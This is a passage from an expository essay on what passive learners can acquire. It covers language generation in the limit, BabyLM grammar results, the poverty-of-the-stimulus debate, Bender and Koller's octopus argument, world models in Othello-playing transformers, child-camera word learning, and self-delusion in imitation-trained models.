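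The principle gives an optimistic picture of learning, because no computer can carry out the ideal learner's calculation, and a finite total of errors can still be far too many for one childhood. Not hearing a rare construction is also weak evidence that it is ungrammatical. If a grammatical construction occurs once in a million sentences, a learner has about a 90 percent chance of hearing 100,000 sentences without it.

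### Producing sentences without identifying the language

A chatbot never has to name the language it speaks. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, therefore changed the learner's task. It sees valid strings as before, in an order that an opponent chooses, but it now has to reach a point after which it produces only valid strings that it has not yet seen. They proved that some procedure can do this for every countable list of candidates, meaning any list whose members one can number 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if it never ends. (Each candidate has to be infinite, or the learner would run out of new strings.)

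If we add every string of *b*'s to each candidate above, identifying the target is as hopeless as before, for the same reason. But a learner that only has to produce valid strings can ignore the *a*'s and always answer with a string of *b*'s longer than any it has seen.

In most lists, no such safe corner is obvious in advance, so the general procedure has to find one. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains that a learner that takes the first candidate that fits the data gets stuck if a larger language containing the target comes earlier in the list. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) outlines the solution. The learner goes down the list and builds a chain of candidates, each of which contains all the strings seen so far and lies inside the ones already in the chain. After n strings, it considers only the first n candidates and produces a new string from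 the last member of the chain.

This works because only finitely many candidates are listed before the target, and any that lacks one of the target's strings drops out when that string appears. The earlier candidates that remain all contain the target, so the target joins the chain. Every later member of the chain lies inside the target, so any string from the last member is valid. The learner still doesn't know which member is the target.

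The procedure can lose breadth because the last member of the chain may be a small part of the target, just as a learner that answers only in *b*'s will never produce a valid string of *a*'s. Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether every successful procedure has to lose breadth in some similar way. Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju proved in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024; conference proceedings 2025) that for some lists the loss is unavoidable. *On the Limits of Language Generation* reaches a similar conclusion for a broad class of generators that includes next-word predictors. If a list fails Angluin's condition, these generators can't cover the whole language without also producing invalid strings. Examples of invalid strings would again remove the obstacle.

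However, the loss need not be severe. Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei showed in 2025 that a learner can always cover at least a fixed share of the target, whereas earlier procedures might cover almost none of it. They later proved that the largest share any procedure can guarantee is one half.

These are worst-case results, and real text isn't chosen by an opponent. Still, they weaken the common inference that a system that produces only good sentences has learned the whole language. It has found some safe part of the language, but may not have learned the rest.

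### Grammar from 10 or 100 million words

Proofs that learning is possible in the limit don't show how much a real learner can learn from a realistic amount of language. The main evidence on this comes from the BabyLM competition. Its usual test of grammar is BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as *the girls sing* and *the girls sings*. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 percent.

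In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, GPT-BERT has the best listed scores, 81 percent after training on 10 million words and 86 percent after 100 million. It learns partly by predicting the next word and partly by filling in blanks using the words on both sides, and the second task is as passive as the first. GPT-2, an older design that only predicts the next word, scored 75 percent after 100 million words.

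Twenty paid adults each took a sample of 335 pairs from the test. They scored close to 90 percent individually, and their pooled answers were 96 percent correct. According to *A retrospective analysis*, adults are a fair standard for a study of children because children seem to process syntax like adults by age five, when they have heard roughly 50 million words. The comparison also favours the models because they usually go through their text several times, while a child hears each sentence once. Linguists also disagree about whether choosing the better of two sentences takes the same skill as recognising a bad sentence on its own, which people can do.

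Top scores have not risen so far in 2026. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) trained four models on 10 million words from this year's BabyLM collection, and all four scored between 68 and 71 percent, although the largest had twelve times as many parameters as the smallest. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English score on this year's leaderboard was 80.75 percent in early May. Its model, trained on French within the 100-million-word limit, scored 86 percent on a similar test of Quebec French, though scores on different tests aren't strictly comparable. The 2026 workshop takes place in late October, so the latest full set of results comes from Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*.

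BLiMP scores rose steadily with the number of words seen in training for all the models that Charpentier and colleagues followed. A few matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP but were well behind it on broader language tasks. The most popular idea among entrants was to arrange the text from easy to hard, as one might for a child, but changing the model's design or what it had to predict worked better.

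In the interactive track, new in 2025, a second language model taught the student model. The teacher could score or correct what the student wrote but could not reveal its weights or probabilities. In the organisers' example, the student continued a passage and the teacher rewrote the continuation to make it grammatical, coherent and relevant. The student trained on the corrected text, then learned to prefer the teacher's version to its own.

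This teaching did not produce better grammar. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reports that the organisers' interactive model scored 72 percent on BLiMP, while a model of the same design trained by plain prediction scored 75 percent. Across all the language tasks, Charpentier and colleagues give averages of 54.1 for the interactive model and 55.4 for the plain one. The interactive model did somewhat better on measures of how closely it resembles people, such as predicting how long readers spend on a word. The best of the entries from *Dialogue Is Not Enough* scored only 56 percent on BLiMP, but they started from a dialogue-trained model that was already weak before it got any feedback.

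The storytelling model in *Once Upon a Time* won the track, but its grammar had barely changed either. Its teacher did not correct grammar, but results were no better with the organisers' teacher, which did. In another entry, feedback on conversations between children and caregivers improved the model's choice of suitable replies but did not change its BLiMP score. Feedback in these experiments seems to have affected how the models used language more than it affected their grammar.

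Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) report in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that no interactive entry beat the best models that learned from text alone. They have merged the interactive track into the main ones, partly for that reason and partly because few people entered it. Four participants are too few to show whether feedback helps, and a program that rewrites sentences is a poor substitute for a parent. But the results show that a model can get most of the way to an adult's score on BLiMP without feedback.

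### The poverty of the stimulus

Noam Chomsky's *poverty of the stimulus* argument is that children seem to master some grammatical rules without enough evidence. The classic example is the English yes/no question. To turn *The boy who is tall can swim* into a question, a speaker moves *can*, the auxiliary verb of the main clause, to the front. A child might instead think the rule is to move the first auxiliary, which would give *Is the boy who tall can swim?* Most questions that children hear fit both rules. By one count, sentences that fit only the right rule make up less than 0.1 percent of speech to children, yet children follow that rule before they are five. Chomsky concluded that they must be born with constraints specific to language.

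BLiMP mostly covers common constructions, so a good score on it doesn't answer this argument. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, tested four of the disputed rules directly. Besides yes/no questions, they included these:

- *islands*, phrases from which a question word can't be moved, as in the faulty *Who did he trust Jack after seeing?*
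- *binding*, which excludes *The boy said the girl likes himself*
- *wanna*, which can't replace *want to* in *Who do you want to laugh?*

They trained models on collections of 10, 30 and 50 million words, about three quarters transcribed speech, after removing the sentences that bear directly on the rules, so any success would have to come from indirect evidence. They also used a collection of 100 million words that included those sentences. For comparison, they tested a five-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of short word sequences and cannot represent sentence structure, and the original GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of text.

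| Percent correct (chance is 50) | Transformer, 10M words | Transformer, 50M words | Five-gram model, 50M words | Transformer, 100M words, unfiltered | Original GPT-2, 40 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2 | 72.2 | 61.4 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Yes/no questions | 55.7 | 53.8 | 56.9 | 51.9 | 78.7 |
| Binding | 52.8 | 65.1 | 43.1 | 73.1 | 77.5 |
| *Wanna* | 77.7 | 84.9 | 74.6 | 92.1 | 43.6 |

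The transformers, the type of network behind current language models, beat chance on all four rules after only 10 million words. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that such models can learn sentence structure from indirect evidence. That is convincing for islands and, with more text, for binding, where the five-gram model did much worse. It is less convincing for *wanna*, where counting word sequences achieves most of the same success, and for questions, where counting did slightly better than the transformer. GPT-2 probably did poorly on *wanna* because it was trained on written text, where the word is rare.

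Putting the direct evidence back made no consistent difference. Yang and colleagues also gave their models three head starts: early practice on nested brackets, attention that follows the grammatical tree of each sentence, and a short memory that lengthens during training. These improved the models' grammar in general but did not reliably help with the disputed rules.

Yang and colleagues conclude that innate syntax is not the only possible way to learn rules of this kind. They concede that children learn most of these rules from less language, and that something beyond the biases tested in the paper must explain why. *A retrospective analysis* considers much of the same evidence and denies that language models have refuted Chomsky, because no model trained on only as many words as a child hears consistently performs at a human level. It also accepts that these failures do not show that innate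 grammar is necessary. The two papers disagree mainly about how well a model must perform. Doing better than chance is enough to show that the input contains usable evidence, but explaining how children learn requires a model that does about as well as they do.

The strong form of the argument, that no general learner could acquire these rules from examples, now looks hard to defend. The original GPT-2, which had no built-in grammar and received no feedback, chose the right yes/no question 79 percent of the time. GPT-5.4, a much later model, scored above 90 percent on every part of the test, but like other chatbots it is not a pure observer. A nativist can accept these results and still object that GPT-2 saw far more language than a child does. At six bytes a word, its 40 gigabytes of training text is nearly 7 billion words, more than a hundred times what a five-year-old has heard. The models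 trained on amounts closer to a child's did not improve on yes/no questions as their text grew from 10 to 100 million words.

People who doubt that grammar is innate can answer that children have more to learn from than a transcript. Yang and colleagues note that sight can't be essential, because blind children learn to talk. Conversation may still supply what a transcript lacks, though experiments with the interactive models have so far produced little evidence that it teaches grammar.

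## Can an eavesdropper learn what words mean?

A model can prefer *the girls sing* to *the girls sings* without knowing what a girl is. Grammar tests such as BLiMP only compare one string of words with another, so even a perfect score would not show whether a learner trained only on text knows what the text is about. Unlike such a learner, the dogs and toddlers who learned words by overhearing could see the toy being named.

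### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that a learner with only text cannot learn what words mean. In their illustration, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A's messages. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

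The octopus manages small talk, because a reply only has to fit what came before. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for B's opinion. The octopus doesn't know what *rope* or *coconut* refers to and couldn't build the device. But B used to answer such messages with congratulations, so the octopus does too, and A may well accept them. She assumes that anyone who writes to her in English means something by it, so she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and begs for help making a weapon. The octopus has nothing useful to send. When Bender and Koller typed a similar plea into GPT-2, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

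The argument behind the story has three premises:

- A language model's training data contains only *form*, the observable marks or sounds of a language.
- Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
- Form alone does not carry enough information for a learner to recover that relation.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent, something a speaker can use the expression to convey. Understanding an expression means working out *i* from *e*. The intent behind *Open the window!* concerns a real window near the speaker and the listener. Words also have a conventional meaning, which stays the same across uses, but Bender and Koller hold that this too must connect to things outside language, since otherwise nobody could check whether a sentence was true.

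Bender and Koller also describe two tests without an octopus. In one, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, with no record of what any program does when it runs, and then has to run one. In the other, a model trains on English text and a large set of photographs, with nothing linking the two, and then has to count the jumping dogs in a picture. Bender and Koller admit that these tests are absurdly unfair, and argue that this is because the training data lacks what the model would need.

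Bender and Koller argue that more text would not help, because people constantly have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise endless replies. This is the weakest part of their case, since it assumes that a learner without meaning can only memorise, and even small BabyLM models can judge sentences that were not in their training text. The story's prediction has also held up poorly, since a chatbot in 2026 can give sensible advice about bears. The chatbot was helped by training text that contained a good deal about bears, however, whereas the octopus had only two people's messages. Bender and Koller could also reply that the reader supplies the meaning of the chatbot's advice, as they say of the octopus's messages. Many chatbots have also learned from pictures, so they do not show what text alone can teach.

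### Meaning without reference

*On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that if understanding an expression means linking it to a communicative intent outside language, a system that deals only in expressions fails by definition. The dispute is then about whether the definition is a good one. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) objects that critics treat "understanding" as one thing. On this view, text is clearly enough for learning how a language is structured but not for learning to act in the world, which also takes motor skills.

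In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the premise that meaning depends on a link to outside objects. Many meaningful words, such as *justice*, have no object to point to, and people easily understand *aphid-sized accordion* although no such thing exists. Even a concrete term like *postage stamp* doesn't get its meaning from the stamps we have seen. If a country issued stamps that were made of glass or too small to see, we would still recognise them as stamps if people paid for them and attached them to letters to get them delivered. Piantadosi and Hill argue that the term's meaning depends on how the concept relates to others such as payment, letter and delivery, which philosophers call its *conceptual role*.

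Text could teach conceptual roles because people's concepts shaped the text. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity produced those movements. They cite a finding that a model trained on text recovers much of the geometry of colour, meaning which colours are close to which. They also cite evidence that after a few examples linking words to the things they describe, language models can match the rest of their concepts to the world.

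Piantadosi and Hill concede that the octopus lacks part of the meaning of *coconut*, since it doesn't know what one looks like. They compare it to people who don't know that water is H₂O, and so couldn't identify water by its chemistry, but who still know a lot about what *water* means.

This is a good answer to the claim that text-only models grasp no meaning at all. It is less satisfying for words used mainly to pick something out, because the same set of relations can fit more than one world. The octopus could learn from text that most people write with their right hand and that the three on a clock face is on the right. But all of this would also be true in a mirror image of the world, so the octopus couldn't tell which side is the right one. A single labelled picture would be enough to show it. Text may therefore leave out only a little, at least for a learner that already has the relations,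 but more text of the same kind doesn't supply what is missing.

### What assertions give away

Text sometimes includes evidence about its own meaning. For example, programmers write *unit tests*, short pieces of code that check whether a program gives the right result. If a test sets *x* to 3 and then asserts that *x* equals 3, a reader who assumes that most such tests pass can start to work out what the first instruction does. Bender and Koller accept that unit tests could help a model learn the meaning of Java, but say the model would need to know what a unit test is and would then be learning from more than form. Ordinary prose offers roughly similar evidence, because people more often state what they believe is true than what they believe is false.

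*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) examines what an ideal learner could learn about meaning from assertions. For any two expressions and any context, the learner can ask whether the expressions have the same value in that context. To succeed, it must represent each expression so that comparing two representations shows whether the expressions have the same value in a given context, but it doesn't have to know what that value is.

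The learner can always succeed if each expression has the same value wherever it appears, as in simple arithmetic. It puts all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first. To represent *2+6*, it asks whether *2+6* equals the first string, then the second, and so on, until the answer is yes at *8*. The same procedure for *4+4* also stops at *8*, so the learner knows the two sums are equal. It represents both by a position in the list, without learning what eight is.

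If values can vary with context, the learner can fail. Suppose a language has a hidden number M, which can be any whole number or infinite, and its programs check whether a number *n* is less than M. If M is infinite, the check is always true. The learner can try *n* = 10, 1,000 and 1,000,000 and get "true" each time, but it has to stop somewhere. M could still be 1,000,001, which would give the same answers so far but make the check false for every larger *n*. Gold's theorem uses a similar trick.

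Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they expect English to be harder than code because what a word like *that* refers to can depend on the speaker's surroundings. Their standard is also very strict, since a single wrong answer about one enormous number counts as failure. If *n* never went above a million, the learner could learn everything it needed about M in about 20 questions by repeatedly halving the range. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect general method, but it does not show that a learner with ordinary text must do badly on ordinary sentences.

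### Models trained on moves and programs

Researchers can also train a model on text about a very small world and look inside it for a record of that world. Kenneth Li and colleagues did this with the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations* (2023). In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and a disc changes colour when the opponent traps it. Li and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next move in millions of randomly generated games. The training data contained only lists of squares, such as F5, D6, C3, with no rules and no mention of a board. After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move in about one case in ten thousand. Another version, whose training data left out every game with a particular opening, did almost as well on games that began that way, so memory of past games can't explain the result.

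To find out how the model did this, Li and colleagues used a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read information from a model's activations. The probe classified each square as empty, black or white. It was wrong 1.7 percent of the time, compared with about 26 percent when it read the activations of an untrained network. The information was therefore in the trained model's activations, but a probe can find information that the model never uses, or compute part of the answer itself.

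An *intervention* tests whether the model uses the information. Li and colleagues paused the model partway through its computation, adjusted the activations until the probe's output gave a different colour for one disc, and then let the computation continue. The model's predictions changed to suit the altered board, with an average of 0.12 mistakes per position about which moves were legal, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. This would not be expected if the model chose moves by looking for common sequences. The intervention also worked for boards that no legal game could produce, which the model could not have seen in training.

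The simplest type of probe had performed poorly at first. Later in 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg showed that this was because it was trained to classify discs as black or white. The model represented which discs belonged to the player about to move and which to the opponent, and a simple probe could detect that easily.

Charles Jin and Martin Rinard tried something closer to Bender and Koller's Java test in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2024). They trained a model to predict the text of short programs that steer a robot around a grid. A probe could read from the model's activations where the robot would be partway through a program, although the training text never showed these intermediate steps. Jin and Rinard then redefined what the commands do and trained new probes to find the robot's position under the new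 definitions, but these probes did worse. If the original probe had only extracted the commands from the activations and computed the robot's path itself, a new probe should have learned the new definitions just as easily.

These experiments count strongly against the idea that predicting text can only teach a model which words tend to follow which. They are weaker evidence that a model can learn what a word like "coconut" refers to. The moves in an Othello game fully determine the board, so everything the model reconstructed was implicit in its input, whereas no list of messages determines what a coconut looks like. Jin and Rinard's training text also included examples of the grid before and after each program ran, which is the sort of partial help that Bender and Koller allow for. The researchers knew that the pattern in the Othello model's activations stood for discs on a board, but the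 model couldn't have picked out a disc from a tray of objects.

### A model that sees through a child's camera

A learner that both sees and hears can look for the things words refer to without acting on anything. *SAYCam* (Sullivan, Mei and colleagues, 2021) describes a collection of video from head-mounted cameras that infants wore for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained on 61 hours of this video, recorded by one child between 6 and 25 months. The footage contained 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, and covered about 1 percent of the child's waking life.

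The model has one network that turns a video frame into a list of numbers and another that does the same for an utterance. The network for frames had already practised on the same child's video, without any words. Training then makes the two lists more similar if the frame and the utterance occurred together, and less similar if they did not. Suppose that *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between frame *i* and utterance *j*. In a batch of N pairs, the loss for frame *i* is

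$$-\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where τ controls how sharply the model distinguishes between similar scores. The fraction is the probability the model gives to the right utterance out of the N on offer. In a batch of four, a model with no idea would give it 0.25, for a loss of 1.39, just as for *wood* in the earlier example. The calculation also runs the other way, from utterances to frames. Researchers call this *contrastive learning*. As in next-word prediction, the data itself supplies the right answer.

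To test the model, Vong and colleagues gave it a word and four frames from the child's video, one of which showed what the word named. Across 22 words, it chose the right frame 61.6 percent of the time, where guessing would score 25 percent. A second model, trained on the same data but with the utterances shuffled so that they no longer matched the frames, scored 26.7 percent. Both models had the same words and pictures, so the difference shows that the first had learned from which words went with which sights. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored only 66.7 percent on the same frames, many of which were hard to classify.

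The model did much worse with photographs of unfamiliar objects on white backgrounds. It got 34.7 percent right across 64 words, compared with 99.4 percent for CLIP. Some of its earlier success therefore depended on familiar objects, such as this child's own ball and stairs.

The model only observed, but its video came from a camera worn by a small child, who chose where to turn his head and so pointed the camera at interesting things. Much of the talk was also for his benefit. We therefore can't assume that the model would have learned as much from a camera on a shelf.

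### What replicated with more children

In their follow-up, *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, Vong and Lake (2025) used automatic transcripts of some 500 hours of SAYCam video and trained separate models for each of three children. On a four-way choice with 41 words, the best models scored 51, 49 and 43 percent. The basic finding replicated, although the scores were modest. More data from the same home helped less than one might expect. For the first child, about three and a half times as much data raised the score on the original 22 words from 57 to 63 percent.

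The models that did worst were trained on recordings of a child whose parents were often heard talking to each other about things that were not in view. Vong and Lake suspect that this gave the models fewer chances to match words with sights. This fits the finding that overheard speech at home does not predict a toddler's vocabulary, though one child is weak evidence. The journal version, Vong and Lake (2026), adds tests on the other children's videos and on new images, and reports that the learned words carried over to some degree.

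The largest test so far, *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026), came out this month. It trained models on 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. The best model chose the right photograph, again out of four, in 81.6 percent of trials with 60 common objects. However, its image-processing part had been trained on about 1.7 billion internet pictures. When that part learned only from the children's video, scores were far lower, about the level Vong and Lake's work would predict, though still above chance with enough data. The gap remained when Frank and colleagues tested the models on frames from children's cameras instead of stock photographs.

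The better model had seen far more than any child, but it was still a passive observer because the internet pictures came without labels. Learning to see from shaky video shot at a toddler's height appears to be harder than connecting words to what the model sees. Children may manage it because evolution has partly prepared their visual system, or because they have better learning methods. Frank and colleagues leave both possibilities open. Outside testing also shaped their result, because they chose which version of each model to keep by its score on a separate set of objects.

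Most of the talk did not help the models learn. By an automatic count, the utterance referred to something visible in only 10 percent of the pairs, though checks by human raters suggest the true figure is about 16 percent. A model trained on just the 10 percent scored 88.8 percent, better than one trained on all the pairs, and removing the 10 percent from the training data sharply reduced accuracy. In *Objects Before Words*, Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026) propose handling the poor match between speech and video by tracking objects over a short stretch of film before linking them to words.

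These results don't show that children learn words the way these models do. One-year-olds recognise few of the test words, despite having had more hours of experience than the models, and then improve very fast in their second year. The models start learning from small amounts of data and improve more gradually. On a harder vocabulary test designed for children aged 5 to 12, the best model scored only 48 percent, partly because many of the words never came up in its training. The tests also consist almost entirely of names for visible things, and a camera is much less help in learning words like *promise* or *because*.

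### Reference and intent

Text seems to be the better source for how words relate to one another. Frank and colleagues also trained a simple model on the children's transcripts alone, and compared its predictions of which nouns are related with adults' judgments. The correlation was 0.45, against 0.31 for the model that learned from video, though the video still added some information that the transcripts lacked.

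Researchers still dispute whether text alone can give a learner reference, the link between a word and the thing it stands for. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) applies newer evidence to the octopus thought experiment. Models trained only on text and models trained only on images arrange their concepts so similarly that a linear transformation can map one arrangement onto the other. This suggests that the text and the unlinked photographs in Bender and Koller's test have more in common than Bender and Koller supposed. But researchers usually need some matched words and pictures to find the transformation, so the result mostly supports the view that a few links are enough.

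Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that speakers don't need their own contact with what they talk about. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of the mathematician Peano. We can refer to him without having met him because our community has a history of using his name, and a model trained on that community's writing might be able to refer to him for the same reason. This makes the octopus's failure to pick out a coconut look less decisive, since hardly anyone could pick out Peano from a row of photographs. But a person who uses the name normally means to talk about whoever others were talking about, and it isn't clear that a model which only continues text does the same.

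Current systems that learn from pictures and text together can do much of what the octopus could not. Frank and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether each utterance referred to something visible in its frame. In a sample that people also rated, the model found 84 percent of the utterances people had marked as doing so, and people agreed with 88 percent of the ones it marked. Bender and Koller's argument covers only systems trained on form, so it allows for this result. Researchers have been divided over models trained only on text. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of researchers in natural language processing agreed that such a model could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

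Communicative intent is even harder to settle. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains the usual distinction between what an expression means in general and what a speaker means by it on a particular occasion. An eavesdropper can learn a lot about other people's intentions, because they often say what they want and then say whether they got it. But this doesn't settle whether the eavesdropper has intentions of its own when it produces a sentence. Piantadosi and Hill think that language models probably do some rudimentary planning as they write, which would be intent in a weak sense. Bender and Koller's octopus has intent in a stronger sense, because it cuts the cable out of loneliness. *The Singleton Fallacy* objects that a creature which does this must already want to communicate and have some idea of what communication is. Next-word prediction doesn't require a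 model to want anything, so a language model may lack the octopus's desire to communicate.

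## Can a learner that never acts form a model of itself?

A learner that only observes sees what others do and what follows, but never the effects of its own choices. The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment, for example, had never sent a message before it cut the cable, so it had never seen anyone respond to one of its own. Such a learner can still pick up facts about what kind of thing it is, but how it tends to act, and what happens when it does, are harder to learn by watching because the data contains no examples.

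### Kittens in a carousel

Richard Held and Alan Hein tried to separate seeing from acting in *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (1963). They raised kittens in the dark, then put them in pairs into a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked and pulled the other around in a carriage, so both had much the same view. Held and Hein then tested each kitten on a visual cliff, a glass surface with a shallow drop under one side and a deep drop under the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the deep side, while those that had ridden gave no sign of telling the two sides apart.

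Held's explanation was that when an animal walks, its brain issues a command and its view then changes to match. The passengers saw the same changes without having given the commands. In 1970 Hein and colleagues had kittens use one eye while they walked and the other while they rode. These kittens later passed the cliff test with the eye they had used for walking and failed it with the other, so the original passengers probably didn't fail just because they were timid or unused to walking.

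Hein and colleagues also let some of the kittens that had ridden in the carousel switch to walking. These kittens took longer to learn to stretch out a leg towards an approaching surface than kittens that had walked from the start. Riding therefore doesn't seem to have given them hidden knowledge like that of Tolman's rats, which showed what they knew as soon as they had a reason to.

Other laboratories had trouble repeating the carousel result. Richard Walk and colleagues (1988) suspected that the passengers had paid less attention, so they let some kittens that could not walk around watch toy cars race on a track. These kittens learned to tell the deep side from the shallow one. Experiments on adults wearing prisms, which shift everything they see to one side, also gave conflicting results. Held found that people adjusted if they walked around but not if someone pushed them in a wheelchair,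 while other researchers found that people could adjust without moving at all. By the late 1970s most researchers thought that moving oneself helps with this kind of learning but isn't essential.

Depth is a fact about the room, however, so a kitten that is carried around has a fair chance of learning it by paying attention. But the kitten sees no examples of how its view changes when it decides to walk, which is a fact about the kitten itself.

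### Mistaking a guess for knowledge

A walking kitten's brain has some record of the commands it has given. A language model that only predicts text has no equivalent record, because its input mixes the words it has written with the words it has been reading. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can cause a specific error of reasoning.

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and a frog is in the other. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trains on records of many such episodes, which show the box the expert opened and its contents, but not what the expert knew. The model learns to predict, correctly, that the expert will open each box half of the time and always find the prize.

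Now the model has to choose for itself. It has no idea where the prize is, so it picks box 1 at random. If it treats this choice as it would treat the expert's, it reasons that an expert would certainly open box 1 if the prize were there, and would never do so otherwise. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid \text{open 1}) = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12} = 1$$

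The model now assigns probability 1 to winning, although its real chance is one half. It would have done the same if it had picked box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

The 1 and the 0 in the formula describe the expert, who knew something. The model's own choice was a coin toss, so it was equally likely wherever the prize was, and both numbers should be one half:

$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid do(\text{open 1})) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12}{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} = \frac12$$

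The *do* marks an *intervention*, an action that comes from outside the process that normally produces it. The model learns nothing from having chosen box 1, but it can still learn from the result, since a frog in box 1 means the prize is in box 2. To make this correction, the model needs information about what causes what. If someone always hid the prize in the chosen box after hearing the model's choice, that choice would justify certainty about where the prize is.

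The error can persist despite contrary evidence. In another example from Ortega and colleagues, the best of five slot machines pays out three times in four and the others one time in four. The expert plays the best machine 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. Suppose a model imitating this expert plays machine 3 and loses. A loss is three times as likely if machine 3 is not the best, so it should lower the odds that machine 3 is the best. But the expert is six times as likely to play machine 3 if it is the best. If the model treats its own choice as the expert's, it multiplies the odds of machine 3 being the best, rather than any one of the others, by six for the choice and divides them by three for the loss, so the odds double.

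Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of twenty turns with this error. In one run, the model played the same bad machine nineteen times and won five times. In another it settled on a different bad machine, and in the third it settled on the best one by chance. When they treated the model's choices as interventions, it tried several machines in each run and was mostly playing the best one by the end.

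Chatbots can make the same mistake in conversation. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says the menu is cheeseburgers, accepts a customer's correction that it is tacos, and says cheeseburgers again when the customer next asks. The assistant's first answer was a guess, but it treats that answer as if someone who had seen the menu had written it. The error is negligible when the conversation already makes the hidden fact clear, which Ortega and colleagues think is true of many practical tasks.

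They also describe a way to train the error out. The learner picks an action and continues from there, and the expert then reveals what it would have done at that point. The learner's loss depends on the probability it had given to the expert's action. Because its own random choices are now part of the history, the learner learns that they carry no information about the hidden fact. But this requires an expert who responds to situations the learner has created, so the learner is no longer a passive observer.

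Recordings can't replace the expert. If the learner opens box 1 and the expert in the recording opened box 2, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Another recording in which the expert opened box 1 doesn't help, because in that episode the prize was in box 1. Adding more recordings doesn't solve the problem. Ortega and colleagues conclude that demonstrations alone can't, in general, teach a learner to act as the expert would, unless the learner also has assumptions about what the expert might have known.

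The deluded model lacks a very small part of a self-model, a way to distinguish what it did from what it saw. Animals seem to have such a way. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy to the senses. Ortega and colleagues mention the hypothesis that this is why people can't tickle themselves.

An abstract published by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes a related problem called *predictor-policy incoherence*. A model that generates a series of actions also implicitly predicts what sort of agent is producing them, and that prediction can mislead it. For example, a model that learned chess from mediocre players might avoid a promising sacrifice because it expects to play the follow-up badly, as those players usually do, even if it could find the right moves itself.

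### Learning from other people's experiments

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask whether someone could learn to be a scientist just by reading about past experiments. They trained agents only to predict an expert's actions, then let them act for the first time in the test.

The simplest task has five variables, A to E, with causal links that change from one episode to the next. The expert sets each variable in turn and observes what happens to the others. It then receives a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chooses the best variable to change. D never affected E in the training data, even indirectly, but in the test the strongest influence on E came from D or passed through it. The agent ran the experiments, detected the link and used it, and its reward was close to the maximum. Its choices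 matched the ideal strategy better than they matched any of four shortcuts, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value of E. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the agent experimented on exactly those five even when it had never seen that combination in training.

This doesn't contradict Ortega and colleagues, because the expert in this task starts out knowing as little as the learner. It sets every variable in turn whatever the hidden links are, so those choices carry no information about the links, and it bases its later decisions on results the learner can also see. The learner can therefore treat its own actions like the expert's without error, which it could not safely do if the expert acted on private knowledge.

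Lampinen and colleagues also answer the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who argued that a system that only finds patterns in data can't reason about actions or experiments. They point out that the results of an experiment are still evidence of cause and effect when someone only reads about them. Web text contains many reports of experiments, from scientific papers to accounts of how somebody fixed a program.

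In a harder task, the agent saw a small scene of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. Only one of these features mattered in each episode, and the agent earned a reward for picking up the object that was unique in that feature. For three trials, it could use a magic wand to make an object unique in one feature and check whether picking it up brought a reward. In the final trial, it had to use what it had learned, without the wand. The training data included explanations in words, such as that shape was the feature that mattered and that this object was the only square. Agents that had to predict these explanations as well as the expert's actions learned more easily, and they coped with new combinations of features.

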